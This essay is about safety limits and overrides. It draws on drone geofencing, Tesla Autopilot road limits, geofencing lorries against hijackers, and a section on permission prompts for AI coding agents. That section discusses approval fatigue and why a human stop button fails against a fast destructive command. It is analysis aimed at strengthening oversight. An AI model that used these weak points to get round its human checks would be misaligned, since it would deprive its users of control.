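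On January 9, 2025, a DJI drone hit a firefighting aircraft over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. The pilot had launched the drone from the roof of a car park in Santa Monica to look at the fire damage, flown it at least 2,500 metres and lost sight of it, according to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025). The drone made a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in the aircraft's left wing. The aircraft landed safely but couldn't fly for four days.

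The collision happened four days before the US change, while the old geofence was still in force, so removing the geofence can't have caused it. News reports still often mentioned the collision alongside DJI's decision.

Whether a working geofence would have prevented the collision depends on where it happened. The Justice Department says the FAA had temporarily banned drones near the fires, and the US Forest Service says the drone violated that ban. But Moore, writing for an association of aircraft owners and pilots, found that the firefighting aircraft's path that day appeared to stay clear of the restricted areas. If so, even a perfect geofence around those areas would not have stopped the drone.

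If the officials are right, the geofence should have stopped the drone and didn't. The pilot's lawyers told Courthouse News that he had relied on the feature and that it had failed. It may have failed because the drone's zone file was out of date. DJI's drones needed an internet connection before take-off to receive new temporary zones, and the fire had started only two days earlier. It is unclear from the published accounts whether this drone had the update.

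A pilot who has learned to expect a geofence to block restricted flights may treat the absence of a block as permission. In September 2025, eight months after DJI's US change, a man flew a drone near a Homeland Security Investigations office in Oregon during a temporary ban. His lawyer, Haub, told the court in *Sentencing Letter* (2025) that the man had believed his Chinese-made drone would not operate in a restricted area. A defence lawyer has every reason to present a client's mistake this way, and the letter doesn't name the manufacturer, but the mistake is an easy one to make.

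### What the counts have shown since

The FAA publishes reports of drones near airports. Magill (2026), in *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*, gives these totals:

| Quarter | Reported sightings |
|---|---|
| October to December 2019 | 382 |
| April to June 2025 | 617 |
| July to September 2025 | 532 |
| October to December 2025 | 304 |
| January to March 2026 | 320 |
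| April to June 2026 | 601 |

The near-doubling in the headline is mostly due to the weather, since sightings rise every spring. The total fell slightly from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, and the last quarter of 2025 had fewer sightings than the last quarter of 2019, when the geofence was in force. These figures are mildly reassuring, but they leave out the quarters just before the change, so they aren't a proper before-and-after comparison. The reports are also unreliable. After an airline crew reported a possible drone near Newark in June 2026, the FAA found no evidence of one.

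Most of the drone sightings over active wildfires in 2025 were at the Los Angeles fires, which began before DJI's change. *Busy airspace* (Avitt, 2026) counts 218 sightings that year, 184 of them at those fires. The other 34, from the rest of the country and the year, still exceed the earlier average of about 18 a year, which comes from a seven-year total of 125. The increase could be real, or people may have been looking harder. After the January collision, a task force arrived in Los Angeles with equipment that could locate both a drone and its operator, and it made 49 detections and intercepts in one day.

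Remote ID data should eventually give a better answer. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis (A11L.UAS.91)* (2025), a study for the FAA by a group of universities, warned that the removal of DJI's geofencing raised further safety concerns. Its flight data ended in November 2024, before the removal, so this was a prediction. According to Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*, the follow-up study found that 58% of drone operations in its 2025 data were above the altitude limits on the FAA's maps. Without the same figure for earlier flights in the same places, nobody can tell how much DJI's change contributed. The researchers could make a better estimate by comparing the number of flights inside the old restricted zones before and after January 2025.

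According to The Watch's *Drones pose increasing risk to airliners near major U.S. airports*, some experts have urged the FAA to consider making every manufacturer block flights near airports. This would also remove a commercial problem, because customers annoyed by one company's voluntary geofencing can buy a less restrictive drone from another.

### Tesla leaves the road to the driver

Tesla's owner's manual told drivers to use Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane, only on controlled-access highways, which have ramps and no cross traffic. The car did not enforce this limit, so drivers could activate it on many other roads.

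In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but can't impose rules, recommended in 2017 that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked them to find better ways to detect whether drivers are paying attention.

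A very similar crash killed another Tesla driver in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. The board blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention. It named Tesla's failure to limit where Autopilot could be used as a contributing factor and repeated its recommendations.

Tesla answered that operational design domain limits don't apply to a level 2 system, because the driver decides where to use it acceptably. This fits the SAE definition of level 2, which requires the driver to supervise throughout. But making drivers responsible does little to protect a driver who has stopped watching the road. General Motors' Super Cruise, also a level 2 system, works only on roads that the company has mapped, so a road limit was technically possible.

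If the map behind a road limit is wrong, the system might switch off in the middle of a bend, and a driver who isn't paying attention would struggle to take over. It makes more sense to enforce the limit when the driver turns the system on, and to give an early warning when a permitted road is about to end.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million vehicles in the United States to strengthen the controls on Autosteer. The update made the alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver's attention when Autosteer was used off controlled-access highways, and suspended drivers from using it if they repeatedly ignored the warnings. It didn't confine Autosteer to those highways. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. The agency noted that cars with the update had crashed, and that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse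 it.

A jury considered the same question in the Benavides case. In April 2019, a Tesla driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot on a road that was not a controlled-access highway when he dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to the driver. It held Tesla liable for about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

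Tesla argued that the driver alone was at fault because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. It said it would appeal and asked the trial judge to set the verdict aside. She refused in February 2026.

A hard road limit would have kept Autopilot off at that junction. It is less certain that this would have saved anyone, because people also drop their phones in ordinary cars, and the driver might have looked down for just as long if he had been steering himself. The verdict doesn't require other carmakers to add road limits, but it shows that they could have to pay damages for leaving them out.

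### The 93% approval rate

A coding agent that asks before each risky step lets its user refuse, but Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accepted about 93% of the tool's permission prompts.

The 93% acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in 200 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.5% of all requests. But a user who accepted 93% at random, without reading them, would have the same overall rate as a diligent user and stop only 7% of the harmful requests. The drop in users' attention that led Anthropic to add the sandbox and auto mode is better evidence of approval fatigue.

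Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong.

Having a user watch the agent and press stop can work well when the agent gradually drifts from its task, but it helps much less against a single bad command. If the user needs five seconds to notice a problem and press stop, a deletion that takes one second will already have finished. Anthropic adds that the user has to be technical and attentive enough to spot the drift, which gets harder as agents write more ambitious commands and as several agents work at once.

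An approval can also outlast the reasons for it. A user may approve a connector to an outside service after checking what it does, but the service's owner can change its behaviour the next day. The user never sees another prompt, even though the connector no longer does what they agreed to.

### A limit that has to hold against the driver

In April 2017, a man stole a beer lorry in central Stockholm and drove it down a pedestrian shopping street, killing five people. The Swedish government later asked the national transport administration to test geofencing in cities with vehicle makers and local authorities. The hope was that geofencing could prevent even an untrustworthy driver from driving a lorry fast, or at all, where lorries don't belong.

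Much of the practical work on vehicle geofencing has involved willing drivers, such as bus drivers whose vehicles slow down automatically in busy areas. Geofencing meant to stop a hijacker has to meet a far higher standard, because a hijacker has a reason to tamper with the system and a bus company that wants its buses to slow down does not.

The cab can't have an override, whereas EU speed assistance must let every driver override it. The system also needs a safe response when it loses its satellite signal. If the lorry then drives normally, anyone with a cheap jammer can get around the limit. If it slows to walking pace, every lorry that enters a long tunnel could become an obstruction. Wheel sensors can cover a short loss of signal, but someone still has to decide what the lorry should do during a long one.

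The limit also works only on vehicles that have it. If 90% of lorries had such a system, an attacker could look for one of the other 10%, or steal a van. Bollards stop all of these vehicles, regardless of driver or software. They would probably have been a better first purchase for that street, though a city can't put them everywhere lorries deliver.

### When someone needs to get past

The best argument for overrides is that the person asking to lift a limit may be right. Wayne Baker, DJI's public safety integration director, described a search for a missing autistic child in bad weather, when the team had no time to explain its permissions. DJI's map of drone rescues lists more than 1,000 since 2013. According to DroneXL, however, the company has no documented case in which a delay in unlocking a drone led to a death.

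Maps are also wrong often enough to matter. In Tampa, Wallace and colleagues found that the centres of DJI's zones around three downtown heliports did not necessarily match the helipads' positions. Pilots only received warnings in these zones. If the zones had blocked flight, they could have stopped harmless flights on one side of a helipad and allowed dangerous ones on the other, and a pilot who knew the map was wrong could not have overridden the block.

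But a rescue team's need for an override is a poor reason to give one to every hobbyist. DJI could have given fire and police services standing permission. For commercial pilots, it could have made the drone unlock when LAANC, the FAA's instant approval system, authorised the flight. Those pilots would then not have had to apply twice, at least where LAANC works, and the block would have stayed in place for everyone else. These changes would have taken money and maintenance, and DJI had no legal duty to make them.

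Overrides can be designed in several ways. A logged exception works immediately but records who used it and why. A second approval requires somebody else to agree. With delayed release, the limit lifts after a fixed wait, during which someone can cancel the request. Their likely effects differ a good deal between cases:

| Case | Logged exception | Second approval | Delayed release |
|---|---|---|---|
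| Search for a missing child | Works at once | Works if someone answers quickly | Too slow |
| Curious pilot at a wildfire | Deters a pilot who expects to be caught | Works if the approver knows about the fire | Gives firefighters time to object |
| Hijacked lorry | Useless | Works if the approver isn't deceived or threatened | Works if the wait outlasts the attack |
| Programmer tired of prompts | Leaves a record of the damage | Works if the approver reads the request | Allows time to cancel a deletion |

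DJI's present system resembles a logged exception, but Remote ID records the flight and not the reason for it. Logging only deters people who expect someone to read the log and find them. In the Los Angeles case, the pilot did not admit that the drone was his until the FBI had searched his home, the prosecutor said in Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025). The judge gave him 14 days in prison, a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution, partly to deter others. Logs can also show where the map needs checking, for example when dozens of pilots override the same zone and give the same reason.

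A second approval adds little if the second reviewer is as tired as the first. If two reviewers each independently approved 93% of harmful requests, both would approve about 86% of them. The second reviewer needs different information, or at least a different stake in the result. DJI's unlocking staff had that independence, but the company had to keep people available day and night, and customers still complained about the wait.

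Delay is an underrated option for actions that can't be undone. An agent could move files to a holding area and delete them a day later, giving the user time to notice a mistake with little inconvenience. Even a ten-minute delay in granting a lorry access might defeat a hijacker who acts quickly, while a haulage company with a legitimate delivery could request access before setting out.

The company can combine these designs, for instance by letting emergency services skip the delay and logging each time they do. It then has to decide who counts as an emergency service and protect their credentials, because a stolen credential would open every zone.
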